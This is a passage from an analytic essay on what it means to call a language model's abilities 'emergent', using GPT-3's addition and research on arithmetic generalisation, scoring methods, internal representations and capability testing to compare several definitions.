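Anyone who knows only that GPT-3's training text contained sums can reject the objective-level claim. The opposite claim, that GPT-3 *was* trained to add, predicts that as long as the model still gets sums wrong, more training should improve its addition, especially on sums that people often write. But the same is true of every other skill that helps predict text, so we learn little about addition in particular. A stricter claim, that there was no selection for addition, would be more interesting because it could be true even of a skill that lowers the loss. Researchers could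 investigate it by removing sums from an open model's training text and training the model again.

### New formats and unusual numbers

A data-level claim lets us predict more about a model when it rules out more kinds of training examples. If a model can add although its training text didn't contain the test sums, it should manage other sums written in the same way. If it can add although the text contained no sums in any format, it should also cope with unfamiliar formats, because it can't have tied its method to a familiar one. Only the first of these claims holds for GPT-3. Its training text contained thousands of other sums, so we have no particular reason to expect it to do well with rare numbers or a new notation.

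Tests of other models suggest this caution is justified. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues studied GPT-J, whose training text is public, in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022). After two worked examples, they asked it to add numbers below 100 to numbers from 1 to 50. It got 88% of the sums right, but its accuracy was 17 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the rarest tenth. Even the rare numbers appeared in the text millions of times. In multiplication, the difference was 78 points. Small, round numbers are both common and easy to work with, so frequency may not explain the whole difference.

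Replacing "plus" with "#", so that GPT-J had to work out the operation from the examples, reduced accuracy to 8%. Even with 16 examples, accuracy was only 26%. The model may have failed to identify the operation as addition, which is a different problem from being unable to add in a new notation.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, replaced each digit with a letter instead, such as Y for 7. The 12 models they tested got between 74% and 99.8% of sums right when numbers of up to 20 digits were written normally, but none got more than about 7.5% right with letters. Some of the smaller models also solved A + B but failed on B + A for up to a fifth of the pairs. Fine-tuning on ordinary sums improved ordinary addition but usually didn't help with the letters, while reinforcement learning carried over somewhat better.

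Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and haven't learned the rules of addition. The results support the narrower conclusion that what the models had learned was tied to ordinary digits. Someone who has only added with digits would also make more mistakes with letters, but with pencil and paper they would probably not fail nine times out of ten. *Semantic Deception* (2025) notes that earlier research supports both memorisation and generalisation in addition. These findings need not conflict, since a model can generalise to new sums without generalising to new symbols.

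Long numbers are a good test because a random sum of two 50-digit numbers has almost certainly never appeared anywhere. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading 2025 models on numbers of up to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. All the models became less accurate as the numbers got longer, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code. Most of the mistakes looked like slips in column addition, either shifting one number sideways or carrying wrongly where a column added up to 9 or 10. These slips accounted for 63% of GPT-5's mistakes, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

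GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer cuts numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so other lengths leave a shorter group at the end. Someone who knew only which sums were in the training text would not have predicted this. We can use a data-level claim to predict where a model is likely to make errors, but the kind of error also depends on how the model reads its input and computes its answers.

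### Tests that nobody thought to run

In the designer-intent sense, the claim implies that the developers may not have tested for the capability and may release a model without knowing about it. This was wrong for GPT-3's addition, because Brown and colleagues tested the model on ten kinds of problem, from two-digit addition to calculations such as 9 × (7 + 5).

Failing to test for a dangerous skill is more worrying than failing to test for addition, which would have done little harm. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) popularised the term "emergent abilities" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They point out that we probably don't know all the tasks that models can do from a prompt, and that risks could emerge as abilities do. Their examples of such risks include inadvertent deception and writing harmful content.

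Even developers who run the right test can miss a capability. CSET points out that tests can usually show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. People also find better ways to use a model after training. For example, asking models to think step by step made them much better at mathematics without any further training. So if a company says it didn't aim to give its model a dangerous skill, outsiders should ask which tests it ran and how hard the testers tried to get the model to show that skill.

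Someone could check whether intent predicts which capabilities developers fail to test for by comparing capabilities discovered only after a model's release with those developers found beforehand. If developers had intended about the same share of both groups, the designer-intent sense would lose much of its value as a warning.

The data-level sense is best for predicting how a model will handle unfamiliar problems, as long as the claim includes a standard for how closely training data must match a task to count as training for it. The designer-intent sense is better for judging what the developers may have overlooked. Claims in either sense are hard to support with evidence, and when the model is commercial, they may be informative only to the company that makes the model.

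### Defining emergence by scale

Wei and colleagues avoid these difficulties by leaving training out of their definition. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. According to *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), researchers use this definition most. Wei and colleagues' examples include both three-digit addition, which next-token prediction rewards, and avoiding popular misconceptions, which it sometimes penalises.

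The definition does well on all three tests. A claim that an ability is emergent in this sense can be false, since many abilities improve steadily with size and others never appear. Anyone with access to several sizes of a model can check the claim without seeing the training text. And if the claim is true, forecasters should be careful about predicting what a large model can do from the performance of small ones.

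But the answer depends on the models. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models rose above chance at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA models did so only at 68 billion. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, although much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models didn't. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's training text, which had more code and more languages, may be part of the reason. Training is therefore part of their possible explanation, even though their definition leaves it out. In their discussion, they also describe the tasks as "not explicitly included in pre-training", but they don't say how close to a task a training example would have to be to count.

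The answer also depends on how researchers score the test, a criticism Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) make in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability q⁵. As q rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of correct answers goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. Steady progress can therefore look like a jump if the test gives no credit for partly correct answers.

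"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored. It reports tests of GPT-3 models of different sizes on four-digit addition. When the score counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test problems, even the small models got some answers right. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

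Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models might still have emergent abilities. Their criticism is strongest against the idea that the jumps are sudden and unpredictable, and weaker against Wei and colleagues' definition, which doesn't mention suddenness. CSET compares emergent abilities to the basketball skills that professional players have but lacked at age five, however gradually they learned them. It also points out that a model that almost solves a problem may be no more useful than one that can't solve it at all. It adds that researchers came up with the smoother scores only after they had seen the jumps.

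*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) builds some of these lessons into a newer definition, which requires a claim of emergence to specify the sequence of models, the distribution of test problems and the score. Such a claim only describes how the models performed and doesn't explain it. Specifying the score plays the same role in the scale definition as specifying a standard of closeness does in the data-level one.

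### Reserving the word for new internal descriptions

Krakauer and colleagues think that scores alone can never establish emergence. They point out that we can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass without following each molecule. Fluid dynamics is a *coarse-grained* description, which leaves out most of the detail and still predicts what happens. They would call a language model's ability emergent only if the network had formed a new coarse-grained description internally and used it to do the task.

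They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

1. *Scaling*: adding more parts leads to a new organisation with a simpler description.
2. *Criticality*: the system reorganises abruptly, as water does when it freezes.
3. *Compression*: the system uses a compressed internal representation to do better or work more efficiently.
4. *Novel bases*: it finds a small set of building blocks from which it can encode many cases.
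5. *Generalisation*: what it learned for one task helps with different ones.

Training matters in this account too. Molecules in a fluid follow a few simple rules, whereas a language model takes in a huge amount of knowledge from text, and training adjusts all its parameters. Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call a behaviour emergent if training had in effect programmed it. They add that claims of emergence become weaker the more information about the world language contains, because a model could copy the detail without forming a simpler description.

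But a behaviour can be trained for and still meet their standard. Othello-GPT's record of the board helps the model predict moves, so training probably selected for it, yet the record is one of their best candidates for emergence. They doubt it for other reasons. One study found that the record was a large collection of rules of thumb, and they consider the evidence that the model uses it to choose moves weak.

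Addition is just as uncertain. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that information about digit sums and carries became readable in the activations at different layers of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. This suggests a compact method for adding but doesn't establish one, because a network may not use all the information that researchers can read from it. Bie and colleagues cite other work in which several separate, flawed mechanisms each pushed a model towards the right sum. To meet the standard, researchers would have to show that a few internal quantities, such as the carries, determine the model's answers.

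We would learn a lot from such a finding. A model that adds using compact internal quantities should handle rare numbers well, and if those quantities don't depend on how the digits are written, it should handle new symbols too. But hardly anyone can check, because researchers need access to a model's internals and have to study each capability separately. So far they have few clear cases. The word would also no longer describe what the developers wanted or what the training text contained, so people would need another word for that.

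Krakauer and colleagues set a higher bar for emergent *intelligence*, which requires using a few general ideas to solve many kinds of problem, often by analogy. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, objects that much human expertise would fail this test. In one experiment, people read a story about a general who splits up an army to attack a fortress from several sides. They were then asked how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. When nobody told them the story was relevant, only 3 of 15 thought of using several weak rays from different directions. Similarly, chess experts lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random.

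The objection is about intelligence and doesn't challenge the standard for emergent capabilities. But it is also a reason to interpret the tests with letters and rare numbers cautiously. If human experts often can't transfer their skills to unfamiliar cases, a model's failure to do so shows that its skill is narrow, not that it has no skill.

### Calling every ability emergent

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, defends the word "emergent" on different grounds. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but nobody can work out from the separate neurons what the whole network will be able to do. The only way to find out is to train it. Havlík compares this with the philosopher Mark Bedau's idea of weak emergence, in which what a system will do can be discovered only by simulating it.

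On this view, the other definitions describe signs of emergence rather than emergence itself. Havlík argues that if companies had built only large models, nobody could have called an ability emergent by comparing them with smaller ones, but the ability would have arisen in the same way. It would also be odd if emergence depended on how steep a curve looks on a graph. Havlík treats the definitions that Rogers and Luccioni collected, including the one about explicit training, as partial aspects of a single process.

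This explains why developers have to test their models, and it connects neural networks with other complex systems. But it applies to recognising cats as well as adding numbers, so it doesn't distinguish surprising abilities from ordinary ones. It also doesn't imply that abilities are unpredictable. Engineers predicted the behaviour of gases from pressure and temperature before anyone could derive it from molecules, and Liu and colleagues found that different language models learn small tasks in much the same order. Researchers can use regularities like these to predict a new model's abilities without deriving anything from its neurons.

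CSET also holds that every ability of a neural network is emergent, but concludes only that the term often has limited usefulness, because emergence is, in Bedau's words, which it quotes too, "the rule rather than the exception". In the invented example, all 100 capabilities would count as emergent, so the entropy of the answer would be zero. It is still worth telling someone that every ability is emergent if they think programmers write a language model's abilities line by line, as they would in a payroll program. Once they know that, hearing that addition is emergent tells them nothing new.
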